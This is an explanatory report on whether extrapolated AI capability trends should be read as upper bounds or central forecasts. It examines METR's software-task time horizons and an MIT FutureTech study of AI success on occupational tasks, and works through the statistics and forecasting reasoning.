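# Extrapolating AI capability trends: upper bound or central forecast?

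## What a projection, a central forecast and an upper bound each claim

In trend extrapolation, a forecaster fits a curve to past measurements and extends it to later dates, assuming that its form and rate persist. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, lists it among the main methods for estimating when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a given level, along with expert surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power.

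METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, provides an example in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The paper plots the release dates of twelve leading models against the length of software task that each could complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. GPT-2, from 2019, managed tasks of two seconds, and o3, from 2025, managed about 110 minutes. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps upward multiply the value by equal factors, the points lie close to a straight line, with task length doubling every 207 days, or roughly seven months. Extended, the line reaches a working month, 167 hours, in mid-2029.

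People read an extrapolated trend line in three ways. Some treat it as a ceiling because growth in computing power and algorithmic progress may slow. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, call their projection of AI at work an upper bound for this reason. Kwa and colleagues treat mid-2029 as a central estimate and name factors that could make progress faster or slower. Others treat the line as a floor. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, expects forecasters who only extrapolate from present capabilities to "dramatically underestimate" what is coming. All three groups can accept the same data and fitted line but disagree about how likely AI is to end up above it.

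### The line and what it measures

Going from 110 minutes to 167 hours is a factor of 91, or six and a half doublings, which takes about 3.7 years at 207 days per doubling. Counting from o3's release in April 2025, that gives the end of 2028. The fitted line reaches 167 hours some months later, in mid-2029, because o3 was above the line.

This calculation assumes a stable relationship, meaning that points that have followed a straight line on a logarithmic scale will keep doing so. It also assumes a continued rate, so that a doubling still takes about seven months in 2028, when the models, budgets and training methods will all have changed. A lasting change in the form or rate of a trend, upward or downward, is a trend break. Sarma and colleagues think the method's main weakness is that a forecaster who assumes continuity cannot foresee a breakthrough or a plateau. That is a reason to trust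 the line less, but not to think it is too high or too low.

What the line means also depends on the measure. The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. It does not tell anyone how long a model can work unattended, as *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on AI coding agents, points out. To find it, METR's researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, run each model on each task about eight times, and fit this formula:

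success rate = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the formula gives 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, but that both doubled in almost the same time. They used 170 tasks. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) put the current set at about 230.

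Other studies track the success rate on a fixed set of tasks. Because a success rate cannot exceed 100%, it cannot grow in a straight line for long, so researchers often convert it to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate. A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, and log-odds of 1, 2, 3 and 4 correspond to success rates of about 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. Equal steps in log-odds therefore add fewer and fewer percentage points, first 23, then 15, 7 and 3, and a straight line in log-odds is an S-curve in success rate. A forecaster who extends that straight line has already allowed for shrinking gains near the ceiling, so a success rate that flattens at 95% may still be following the trend.

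Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index covers more kinds of test than the time horizon does, but its points do not correspond directly to hours of work. Anyone who extends an ECI trend therefore still has to explain what a system with the projected score could do.

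### Projections and forecasts

A conditional projection states what follows if given assumptions hold, without claiming how likely they are. A recent example is in *The Customer Is the Builder*, which fits two straight lines to the logarithm of METR's horizons, one starting in 2019 and one in 2023. It extends each line to the dates at which the horizon equals a working day (8 hours), week (40), month (167) and year (2,000), and describes these dates as an extrapolation "if the fitted trend continues". It also gives a range around each date, based on 10,000 random resamplings of the models. That range is also conditional, because it shows how much the dates vary with the choice of models but leaves out the chance of a trend break.

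Demographers have distinguished projections from forecasts since the 1940s. Keyfitz (1984) explains why in *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting*. P. K. Whelpton, the pioneer of the field, called his figures for future population "estimates", and no one objected to the word until the mid-1940s, when the birth rate began to rise and the official forecasts went badly wrong. The embarrassed statistical agencies had to keep publishing because demand for the figures was strong, but they worried that the public would come to distrust their censuses and surveys too. They began calling the figures "projections", which worked out the consequences of a set of assumptions without endorsing them, so no one could blame the agency when the population turned out differently.

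Users kept reading the projections as forecasts, reasoning that a census office would hardly publish numbers that nobody could use or pick assumptions that it found unreasonable. Keyfitz calls this arrangement a useful fiction. *Introduction*, an essay on the need to rethink population forecasting, explains that a projection is correct by definition unless someone has made an arithmetical or similar error, whereas a forecast, in Donald Pittenger's 1980 definition, is a projection "selected as a likely outcome". Selecting a projection as likely makes a claim about the world. Someone who reads that AI will handle month-long tasks in mid-2029 "if the trend continues", and passes on the date without the condition, has made that selection, perhaps without noticing.

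Keyfitz reports that in 1982 the United States Census Bureau still presented its population figures only as the results of stated assumptions about births, deaths and net immigration, which it assumed to be 450,000 a year. The United Nations had largely stopped doing this. It described its medium variant as the course that seemed "more likely to occur" and its high and low variants as a plausible range. Keyfitz could not tell what "more likely" meant. "Upper bound" is unclear in the same way when a forecaster applies it to an AI trend without giving a probability.

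### The 10% condition

A central forecast is the median of the forecaster's probability distribution, so she thinks the outcome is as likely to be above it as below it. An upper bound is a level that the outcome is unlikely to exceed, with a stated probability, such as 90%, of staying at or below it. A lower bound is a level that the outcome is similarly unlikely to fall below. A strict upper bound is a level that no outcome can exceed, such as 100% for a success rate.

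A fitted trend line is not a strict bound. Regression runs the line through the middle of the data, so unless the fit is perfect, some past models lie above it. In the METR data, o3 lies above the line by a margin that Kwa and colleagues found hard to attribute to chance (p = 0.006). Anyone who calls the line an upper bound must therefore mean that future models will probably not exceed it.

The trend line is a 90% upper bound only if the chance of ending up above it is at most 10%. A forecaster can have excellent reasons to expect a slowdown and still put the chance higher than that. Suppose she gives 60% to a slowdown, 25% to the trend continuing and 15% to faster-than-trend progress. If the trend continues, small deviations will leave AI slightly above the line about half the time. Her chance of an outcome above the line is then 15% plus half of 25%, or 27.5%. The line is higher than her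 central forecast, and she can fairly call it optimistic, but it is a 72.5% upper bound rather than a 90% one.

To get to 90%, she would have to be much surer of a slowdown. Even if she rules out faster progress, she needs to put at least 80% on a slowdown, because the remaining 20% splits evenly above and below the line. If she gives faster progress a 5% chance, she needs 85%. Evidence that chips, money or new algorithms are running short bears on the probability of a slowdown, but it doesn't settle how to divide the rest between on-trend and faster progress. Someone who has never looked at what might speed AI up can't justify putting the chance of faster-than-trend progress under 10%.

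By the same test, a trend line is a floor only if there is at least a 90% chance of ending up above it. Erdil's argument does not establish this for a chart like METR's, and he does not really claim that it does. He grants that extrapolation is often the more reliable way to predict the rate of progress on tasks that AI can already do with some minimal competence. He objects to using it for tasks that current systems do very badly or cannot do at all. Remote office work and robotics had no good benchmarks when he wrote, and if they had, a straight line through scores near zero might have put success decades or even centuries away. Since he expects most of the future economic gains to come from such tasks, he thinks extrapolators will miss most of what matters. This is a serious argument against using present capabilities to forecast the breadth or economic effect of AI ten years out, but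 it is much less informative about where the time horizon on software tasks will be in 2029.

The central reading is therefore the default for a forecaster who knows nothing that favours one side. By symmetry, her median falls on the trend line. Kwa and colleagues come close to this position. They think training models to act as agents and automating AI research would more likely speed the trend up, while limits on computing power could slow it down. But they do not claim to have shown that these forces balance, and the default applies only until someone has weighed them.

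### Levels and dates

An upper bound on AI capability at a given date is also a lower bound on the date when AI reaches a given capability. The highest level that any model has reached so far can only rise or stay the same, so AI is below a certain level in mid-2029 if and only if it will reach that level after mid-2029. Many AI forecasts give a date, and "upper bound" next to a year is easy to misread as the latest year in which something will happen, when it means the earliest likely one.

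| How one reads the METR line | Chance that AI is above the line in mid-2029 | When AI handles month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling (90% upper bound) | At most 10% | Probably after mid-2029 (at least 90%) |
| Best guess (central forecast) | 50% | As likely before mid-2029 as after |
| Floor (90% lower bound) | At least 90% | Probably before mid-2029 (at least 90%) |

Kwa and colleagues also give an 80% interval, from mid-2028 to mid-2030, for the date when AI can do month-long tasks. Taken at face value, this leaves a 10% chance that AI can do them before mid-2028, so the early end of the interval is the 90% upper bound on capability, about a year ahead of the trend line. They add that the interval covers only noise in the data and choices of method. Most of their uncertainty comes from possible changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work, and including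 these would widen the interval.

### What would count against each reading

No measurement can refute a conditional projection, because if the trend breaks, the condition has failed and the projection no longer applies. Measurements can, however, count against reading the trend line as an upper bound, a median or a lower bound. Suppose METR tests a new leading model and finds it above the line. This result had at most a 10% chance if the line is a 90% upper bound and a 50% chance if it is the median, so it favours the median by at least five to one. A model below the line favours the upper bound by at most two to one. For a 90% lower bound, the same ratios apply with above and below exchanged. A single model above the line is therefore fairly strong evidence against an upper bound, though anyone who states a 90% bound should expect it to be exceeded one time in ten.

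Ten models above the trend line are not ten times as strong evidence against it as one model, because successive models share causes and one trend break can lift all of them. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's later data, puts the doubling time from 2024 onward at about 3.5 months, or growth of roughly ten times a year, compared with 3.3 times under the original seven-month line. That counts heavily against the seven-month line as an upper bound. A long run of results on one side also counts against it as a median, though the run is still only one episode. Checking whether a forecaster's central forecasts are really central requires many separate forecasts, with about half of the outcomes above and half below. The post also charts three continuations: doubling every seven months, doubling every 3.5 months, and a gradual return to the slower pace by the end of 2026. People need to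 agree on which of these they mean by "the trend" before arguing about whether it is an upper bound.

Demography has many old forecasts to check. In *Can Knowledge Improve Forecasts?*, Keyfitz (1982) refers to some 1,000 population forecasts that he had compared with what later happened, and they left ample room for improvement. But he estimated that the error in a typical population forecast takes 20 or 30 years to discover. Errors in forecasts of AI trends can show up much sooner. If the horizon doubles every 3.5 months when the forecaster expected seven, it will be more than three times her forecast within a year.

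The measure itself also changes quickly. In its January update of the time-horizon measure, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, moved to different testing software and re-estimated 14 models, whose horizons shifted somewhat. A revision like this can move a model across a trend line even if its abilities haven't changed. METR also says on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes new measurements, that it may skip some releases entirely. For others to be able to check an upper bound, the forecaster has to name the version of the measure along with the date and the probability.

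## A projection of AI at work that its authors call an upper bound

In the 21 July 2026 update of their spring paper, Mertens and colleagues project that if recent trends persist, leading AI models will complete most text-based work tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. They call this an upper bound but give no probability, so readers have to judge from the data and the authors' reasons how surprising a higher success rate would be.

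The study comes from MIT FutureTech, a group of economists, computer scientists and engineers. They wanted to know whether AI spreads through work in "crashing waves" or as a "rising tide". In a crashing wave, AI quickly goes from failing to succeeding at a narrow set of tasks, and people who do other tasks notice little until AI reaches theirs. In a rising tide, AI gets somewhat better at almost everything at once. The researchers found a rising tide, and their projection extends that trend to the end of the decade.

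### How workers rated the models

The study starts from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists what people do in each occupation. The researchers kept 11,768 of its 18,786 tasks, those for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save a worker at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then wrote short, concrete examples of each task. In one, which takes about five minutes, a restaurant's till has broken down and a waiter has to write three bills by hand for a table of five, with happy-hour discounts and two tax rates. In another, which takes about a week, a training specialist at a manufacturer has to design a nine-month programme for future supervisors on a budget of $150,000. Every example had to contain all the information needed and require only a written answer.

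The researchers gave the examples to 41 models, the newest from August 2025, with the same prompt, default settings and a limit of 700 words. They recruited judges through Prolific, an online platform for survey participants. Judges had to live in the United States and have at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each rated five models' answers to the same example and did not know that AI had written them. The April version of the paper uses 17,205 ratings, and the July version uses more than 60,000, on more than 6,000 tasks.

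Judges scored each answer from 1 to 9. A 1 means that someone would have to start again from scratch, a 7 that the answer is just good enough to use without edits, an 8 that it matches average human work, and a 9 that it is better than that. The headline results count a 7 or more as success. For models released in 2025, the April version's curves put success on a 1.5-hour task at about 65% by that standard, 55% for an 8 or more, and 30% for a 9. AI shows no sign of improving more slowly at the higher standards. The log-odds of success rose between the older models and those of 2025 by 0.31 for a 7 or more, 0.39 for an 8 or more, and 0.47 for a 9, each with a standard error of about 0.1.

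Some features of the design raise the success rates. The researchers left out tasks where a language model would save little time, which removes most physical work, and they gave the models information that an employee would often have to find. They also suspect that the occupations they found hard to survey are harder to automate. Other features probably lower the rates, since the models could not ask questions or open files, and nobody tuned the prompt to get better answers. All of these features affect the level of success, but they affect the growth rate, and so the slope of the projection, only if their effect changes from one generation of models to the next, for example because newer models would have gained more from using tools.

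### The fitted trend

Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, success on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% to just over 70%. To extend this trend, the researchers fit an equation to the ratings of leading models:

log-odds of success = α + δ × R + β × log₁₀ T

R is the model's release date in years, T is the time a worker would need for the task, and α is a constant. In the April version, δ is 0.369 and β is −0.387, so a year of progress raises the log-odds of success by almost as much as a tenfold increase in task length lowers them.

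Since the equation is a straight line in log-odds, gains shrink as the success rate nears 100%. A success rate of p grows by δ × p × (1 − p) a year. With δ at 0.35, that is about 9 percentage points a year at a success rate of 50%, 7 points at 70%, 3 points at 90% and 1 point at 97%. The projection therefore already assumes that the last errors are the hardest to remove, so this difficulty is a reason to call it too high only if gains near the top will shrink even faster than the curve implies.

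The fitted line describes the average of a group of "leading models", so the best single model is probably above it. For the second quarter of 2024 the group has three members, including GPT-4, which was by then more than a year old. For the third quarter of 2025 it has about ten, including smaller models such as o4-mini. The researchers found a similar pattern when they repeated the analysis with a stricter definition of "leading", which leaves only GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last quarter. Still, the average of a group is an odd choice for an upper bound on what the best AI can do.

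### Longer tasks are only slightly harder

The low value of β is the study's most unusual finding. In *How will AI automation hit*, an MIT business school summary of the July version, Murray reports that success falls by only six or seven percentage points when tasks become ten times longer. In the April version, leading models of late 2025 succeeded on about 79% of five-minute tasks and about 60% of 24-hour tasks, a drop of 19 points for a task 288 times as long. Success falls much more steeply with task length on METR's software tasks.

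With a steep slope, AI succeeds at nearly all short tasks and fails at nearly all long ones. As models improve, the boundary moves towards longer tasks, and success on tasks of a given length jumps when the boundary reaches them, which is the crashing wave. With a flat slope, each new generation of models does a little better at every length. The researchers also tested whether newer models had improved more on long tasks than on short ones. The estimate was −0.032 with a standard error of 0.052, so they found no evidence that the slope is changing.

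Mertens and colleagues suggest why success falls only gradually as tasks get longer. Suppose a task contains a chain of critical steps, and a model fails at its first fatal mistake. If a task that takes ten times as long had ten times as many critical steps, success would fall steeply with length. But if much of the extra time goes into work that doesn't depend on earlier steps, the chain grows more slowly and so does the failure rate. Writing a week's worth of training plans may be like this, since a weak paragraph on budgets need not ruin the one on mentoring. Personal care and service jobs are an exception, with a slope about three times as steep as the average. The slope may also look flat partly because judges estimated how long each task would take, and random errors in such estimates make a slope look flatter than it is. METR instead timed people doing the work.

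The flat slope also makes time horizons grow quickly. A year of progress offsets about a ninefold increase in task length, so the length at which models succeed half the time doubles every 3.8 months, close to METR's recent pace. Yet over the fifteen months of the study, the same progress raised the success rate at any given length by only 8 to 11 percentage points. Mertens and colleagues point out that if the slope were nearly zero, a tiny improvement would produce an enormous jump in feasible task length. They therefore prefer to track success rates, which seems reasonable. Their horizon also depends heavily on the success rate required. At 50% it was about three hours in mid-2024, but at 80% it was never more than about five minutes, even in late 2025.

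The flat slope also explains the published range of 88% to 97%, which mostly reflects differences between tasks rather than a margin of error. Starting from the April version's 60% for day-long tasks and 79% for five-minute tasks, 4.75 years of progress at 0.35 a year gives 89% and 95%, which spans most of the published range. The range is thus little help in judging how far off the whole set of curves could be.

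### A check with a different curve

The straight line in log-odds is an assumption, so Mertens and colleagues tried another. The logistic curve follows if the number of critical steps a model can manage before its first fatal mistake has a particular bell-shaped distribution on a logarithmic scale. If fatal mistakes instead strike at random as the work goes on, the success rate takes this form:

success rate = exp(−C × T^κ)

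C sets how often mistakes occur, and κ sets how quickly they build up with task length. With κ equal to 1, every additional minute of work carries the same risk. The matching regression is a complementary log-log model. The April version reports that the projections are robust to this change.

Simple arithmetic suggests why. If a success rate rises from 60% to 70% in fifteen months and progress continues at the same pace, the logistic curve gives about 93% in the second quarter of 2030 and the alternative gives about 91%. The alternative reaches 93% about seven months later, a small difference for a forecast almost five years ahead.

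However, this check is limited because both curves assume steady progress on their own scale and eventually reach 100%. If some tasks are beyond every language model, or if some judges reject even excellent work, success will level off below 100% and neither curve will show it. The authors warn that other curves could give materially different dates for reaching a high success rate.

### The reasons for the label

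Mertens and colleagues say progress may slow because of limits on its inputs. Developers have already increased the computation used for leading models by several orders of magnitude, and further increases may become prohibitively expensive. Algorithmic progress may be slowing, and physical limits may increasingly constrain improvements in chips. Neil Thompson, a co-author of the paper and director of MIT FutureTech, discussed the cost problem at a public event in June, transcribed in Brookings' *AI and Economic Mobility* (2026). He said about 80% of the improvement in larger models comes from using more computing power. He compared this to a car industry that goes from a Model T to a Lexus and then to a Ferrari. Each car is better but costs far more than the last, and buyers cannot keep paying more forever.

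If the authors are right to worry about these inputs, the projection is more likely too high than too low. But a 90% upper bound requires at least 80% confidence in a slowdown, and the authors write only that progress "may" slow. They also list only factors that could slow AI down, and none that might speed it up, such as AI systems that help to build better ones.

The paper's wording is also in tension with itself. The April version calls the estimates "best interpreted as an upper bound under continued trend growth", but under continued trend growth the projection is the expected result. It becomes an upper bound only if nothing faster than the trend is plausible, which needs an argument. Elsewhere the authors describe the projection as "aggressive", which suggests that they use "upper bound" more modestly, to name a high scenario like the high variant in a population projection, without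 implying a definite probability.

Outside the paper, the same numbers are presented more like a forecast. Mertens told Murray that by the end of the decade these models "will be extremely capable on many tasks", with no condition attached. However, "extremely capable" is vague enough to cover a success rate well below 93%. Murray's article repeats the upper-bound label, so its readers will take the figures as a ceiling. Axios' *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative* (2026), a news report on the April version, omits the label and says that AI could handle 80% to 95% of text-based tasks by 2029 "at the current pace". Its readers will probably take the figures as the expected course of events.

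Mertens, one of the authors, says that the gradual pace in the projection "gives us time" to adapt. Part of this argument holds even if the projection is not an upper bound, because if AI improves a little at every kind of task, workers can see the change coming, however fast it is. But how much time they have depends on the growth rate. They have at least until 2030 before AI reaches these success rates if the projection is an upper bound, but there is an even chance that they have less time if it is a central forecast.

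The projection probably does overstate how much work AI will take over. Mertens and colleagues stress that a 70% success rate does not mean that firms can or should automate 70% of tasks. In practice, the information that the study supplied to the models may be scattered, costly to integrate or subject to regulation, and setting up a system may cost more than it saves. However, the study applies the label "upper bound" to the growth of AI capabilities, where the argument for it is weaker than it would be for automation.

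### Half the growth rate, or double

The two success rates for 1.5-hour tasks are enough to calculate how much the label matters. The figures below are this report's own calculations and do not appear in the paper.

A success rate of 60% has log-odds of 0.41, and 70% has log-odds of 0.85. The log-odds rose by 0.44 in 1.25 years, or about 0.35 a year, close to the 0.369 that the researchers estimated in April from the full set of ratings for leading models. If this rate continues for the 4.75 years from the third quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2030, the log-odds will rise by another 1.68 to 2.53, which corresponds to a success rate of 93%. The table compares this with progress at half and at twice the rate.

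| Growth in log-odds from late 2025 | Success rate in 2030-Q2 | Failure rate in 2030-Q2 | When success reaches 93% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the past rate (0.18 a year) | 84% | 16% | Early 2035 |
| The past rate (0.35 a year) | 93% | 7% | 2030-Q2 |
| Double the past rate (0.71 a year) | 99% | 1.5% | Around the start of 2028 |

Halving the rate of progress for almost five years lowers the projected success rate by only nine percentage points, and doubling it adds only six. In either case, AI succeeds at most of these tasks. The rate of progress has a much larger effect on the date, as AI could reach 93% at any time from about 2028 to 2035. The upper-bound label therefore matters little to someone who wants to know roughly how good AI will be in 2030, but a lot to someone planning a retraining programme around the year AI reaches a certain standard.

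The level matters more where mistakes are expensive. If growth slowed to half its past rate, a firm that has to check and repair every failed answer would face more than twice as many failures as it would if the past rate continued. If the rate doubled, it would face about a fifth as many. The quality standard matters even more than the growth rate. If answers better than average human work make up 30% of the total in 2025 and their log-odds also grow by 0.35 a year, they will make up only about 70% in 2030.

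Thompson's figure of 80% allows a rough estimate of how much a shortage of computing power would slow progress, assuming that the figure applies to these log-odds and that nothing else changes. If growth in computing power had stopped completely in late 2025, progress would have continued at a fifth of its past rate, and success would reach 77% in 2030 and 93% in about 2049. If the contribution from computing power had halved instead, success would reach 86% in 2030 and 93% in mid-2033. A later slowdown would have less effect, so anyone who expects a shortage also needs to say when it would begin. If progress keeps its past rate until the start of 2028 and then slows to half that rate, success reaches 89% in 2030 and 93% in the autumn of 2032.

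### How firmly the data fix the rate

The April version reports a standard error of 0.038 for its growth rate. Changing the rate by two standard errors either way would put success in 2030 between about 90% and 95%, a much narrower range than in the table. But this error measures disagreement among the judges. It does not include the uncertainty from having few leading models in the study, or the chance that future models will improve at a different rate. The trend spans fifteen months, and the projection extends it by almost four times that length.

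The July version has more than three times as many ratings as the April version, and its projection is slightly higher. The April version projects 80% to 95% for 2029, and the July version projects 88% to 97% for 2030. Extending the April range to 2030 at its own growth rate gives about 85% to 96%. The estimated time in which the failure rate halves also fell, from 2.4–3.2 years to 2.2–2.8 years. Because the new ratings changed the results so little, the April result was not a fluke of which judges were sampled. The update doesn't test whether the trend has continued, since both versions end with models from the third quarter of 2025.

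The newest models in the study were thus almost a year old when the July version came out, so the study doesn't capture any change of pace since August 2025. Such a change could be detected before 2030. On tasks that take an hour and a half, the past rate of progress implies a success rate of about 77% for leading models from the third quarter of 2026, compared with 74% at half that rate and 83% at double. A thousand new ratings would have a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, or somewhat more because each judge rates five answers. That is precise enough to detect a doubling of the past rate, but detecting a slowdown to half would take a larger sample or another year.

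## How the choice of curve and of starting date decides the forecast

Replacing one S-curve with another barely changed Mertens and colleagues' projection, because a success rate has to level off by 100% on either curve. METR's time horizon has no such limit, so the choice of curve and starting year can shift the forecast date for AI completing month-long tasks by years, or lead to a forecast that it never will.

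### From task times to a trend line

Kwa and colleagues first timed programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists, with about five years' experience on average, as they worked on the tasks. These people made more than 800 attempts and spent 2,529 hours on them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts (for two attempts, the square root of the product of their times), so one very slow attempt has less influence than in an ordinary average. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves because they had no usable timings for them.

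They then scored each model's attempts as passes or fails and fitted its success curve, which crosses 50% at the horizon. Each task from a family of n related tasks has a weight of 1/√n in this fit, so nine variants of one puzzle count as much as three unrelated tasks.

The trend itself comes from another regression, with one point per model:

log h = a + b × release date

With natural logarithms and dates in years, a line with slope b gives a doubling time of 0.693/b years, so METR's doubling time of 207 days corresponds to a b of about 1.22. The line accounts for at least 96% of the variation in the logarithms (R² ≥ 0.96). The 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 166 to 240 days.

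That interval is narrow given how uncertain each model's horizon is, because the errors are shared across models. If the sample happens to contain easy tasks, every model looks better and the whole line moves up without becoming steeper. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope than in any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, came to the same view after adding failed human attempts and the uncertainty in human times to the analysis. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias that would affect the slope. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for long tasks are too short, and horizons have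 grown faster than the line shows.

The slope of the trend is known more firmly than the current time horizon, which helps distant forecasts because they depend more on the slope. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with o1, which has a horizon of 39 minutes. If the horizon doubles every 218 days, AI would reach month-long tasks 4.8 years after o1's release. That would take 0.6 years longer if o1's true horizon were half as long, and 4.8 years longer if each doubling took twice as long.

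Kwa and colleagues found their two-year interval around mid-2029 by randomly changing the data 10,000 times for each source of noise and refitting the line each time. (The paper's introduction gives a wider interval, which ends in mid-2031.) Every fit is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so none allows the trend to speed up or slow down after 2025. Kwa and colleagues warn that "real forecasts will have larger error than this naive extrapolation".

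### Where the line begins

In January 2026 METR published doubling times of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The table extends each rate from Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025 and had a horizon of 320 minutes in the same data.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Month-long tasks (167 hours) | Year-long tasks (2,000 hours) |
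|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | July 2028 | July 2030 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | September 2027 | December 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | February 2027 | December 2027 |

Changing the starting date shifts the forecast for month-long tasks by about a year and a half and for year-long tasks by two and a half years, even though all three fits include the same newest models. It also affects how plausible it is to read the trend as an upper bound. A forecaster who expects a slowdown can treat the 89-day line as an upper bound with some confidence, but has much less reason to treat the 196-day line as one, because AI progress could slow considerably from its recent pace and still end up above it.

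An early start gives a longer record, which averages over several changes in how developers build models. It also avoids assuming that the latest method will keep producing gains. The argument for a late start is that the next models will resemble those of 2025 more than they resemble GPT-2. Since 2024 developers have used reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to train models to reason at length and to act over many steps. Kwa and colleagues think this could keep growth high, but they also allow that it may have been a one-time gain. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the pace will drop once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power, in 2026 or 2027.

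A late start also leaves few data points. Kwa and colleagues had only seven leading models from 2024 and 2025 and said they had low confidence in the trend since 2024. METR's January update gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, but no interval for the doubling time since 2024. Also, a forecaster who picks the starting date after noticing a bend in the chart will find a steep line beyond the bend, even if the bend arose by chance. Kwa and colleagues recommend a change-point analysis, which tests whether the slope changed by more than chance would explain.

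While preparing "Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks", METR found that its estimate depended on the starting date. Its early work covered only models from 2023 and 2024, and gave a doubling time of about six months. When it kept only the models from 2024, the doubling time fell to about three months. METR concluded that no extrapolation from these data would be robust, so it wrote 66 very short tasks, some of which take a person only a second or two, to measure GPT-2 and GPT-3 as well. Including these older models led to the published estimate of seven months.

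Some of the recent speed-up comes from changes to METR's tasks rather than from the models. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old tasks and is 131 days with the revised set, for mostly the same models. The revision made the trend line steeper because it lowered the horizons of two earlier models, both versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%, and raised those of the later GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. METR considers the new set an improvement but says it probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty and so a slightly different trend.

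### The correction of March 2026

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the success curves. It had penalised steep slopes, a kind of regularisation meant to stop a curve from following noise. According to METR's March note, the penalty made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong model passes most of the short tasks and many of the long ones, and a shallower curve through those results crosses 50% at a longer task length. This made the horizons of strong models too long. Weak models tended to get horizons that were too short. The correction lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%.

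This change affected the forecast only slightly. A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, which delays the forecast date for month-long tasks by one month if the doubling time is 89 days and by two months if it is 196 days. The reduction also makes the trend slightly less steep, because it lowers the newest points most.

Most of the other, equally reasonable choices described in the note also lower the horizons of recent models. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a corrected horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes, which falls to 7 hours and 11 minutes without the tasks that METR has made public. Fitting other curves to success against task length reduces recent horizons by up to 35%. In one test, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, although it had failed a few of these very easy tasks. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because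 without those failures the logistic curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

Each of these choices affects the forecast date less than the starting year does. Even the drop from 12 hours to about 7 is only three-quarters of a doubling, which moves the date by two to five months. The choices matter more for judging whether the trend is bending, because that depends on the last few points.

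### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

Many technologies grow fast at first and then level off, and forecasters often describe this with a logistic curve, this time with the horizon itself on the vertical axis:

H(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

L is the ceiling, k the early growth rate, and m the midpoint, the date at which the horizon reaches half of L. Long before m, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 beside it hardly matters. The curve is then almost the same as

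H(t) ≈ L × e^(k(t − m))

which is ordinary exponential growth at rate k. In this formula L and m matter only through the product L × e^(−km). If a forecaster doubles the ceiling and moves the midpoint one doubling time later, the product is unchanged, and so is the early part of the curve. Early data can therefore show how fast the horizon is growing, but they are consistent with a ceiling of a week, a year or a century.

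The ceiling noticeably slows growth only when the horizon gets close to it. The logistic curve lies below the matching exponential by the fraction H/L, the horizon divided by the ceiling, and its growth rate is below the early rate k by the same fraction. Growth is therefore 1% slower than k when the horizon is at 1% of the ceiling, and half as fast when it is at half the ceiling. Suppose the horizon is 12 hours, close to METR's figure for Opus 4.6, and the early doubling time was four months.

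| Ceiling | Current doubling time | Horizon two years later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 months | 768 hours |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 4.0 months | 557 hours |
| A working month (167 hours) | 4.3 months | 139 hours |
| A working week (40 hours) | 5.7 months | 39 hours |

METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 3.5 to 5.3 months. Only the last row falls outside it, and this is weaker evidence against that row than it seems, because the interval describes average growth over almost three years and a ceiling of 40 hours would have slowed only the last few models. Yet two years later the horizon is 20 times as long in the first row as in the last. On the page where it publishes new measurements, METR explains that it doesn't fit a logistic curve because, with data only from the left side of the curve, small differences can produce very different ceilings.

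This argument doesn't make a ceiling unlikely. A forecaster may have good reasons to expect one, such as the cost of computing power, but they have to come from evidence other than the chart.

### A curve that had already turned

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's data in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They used 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). The curve's midpoint fell on 6 June 2025, and the curve implies that each month after that adds fewer minutes to the horizon than the month before. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

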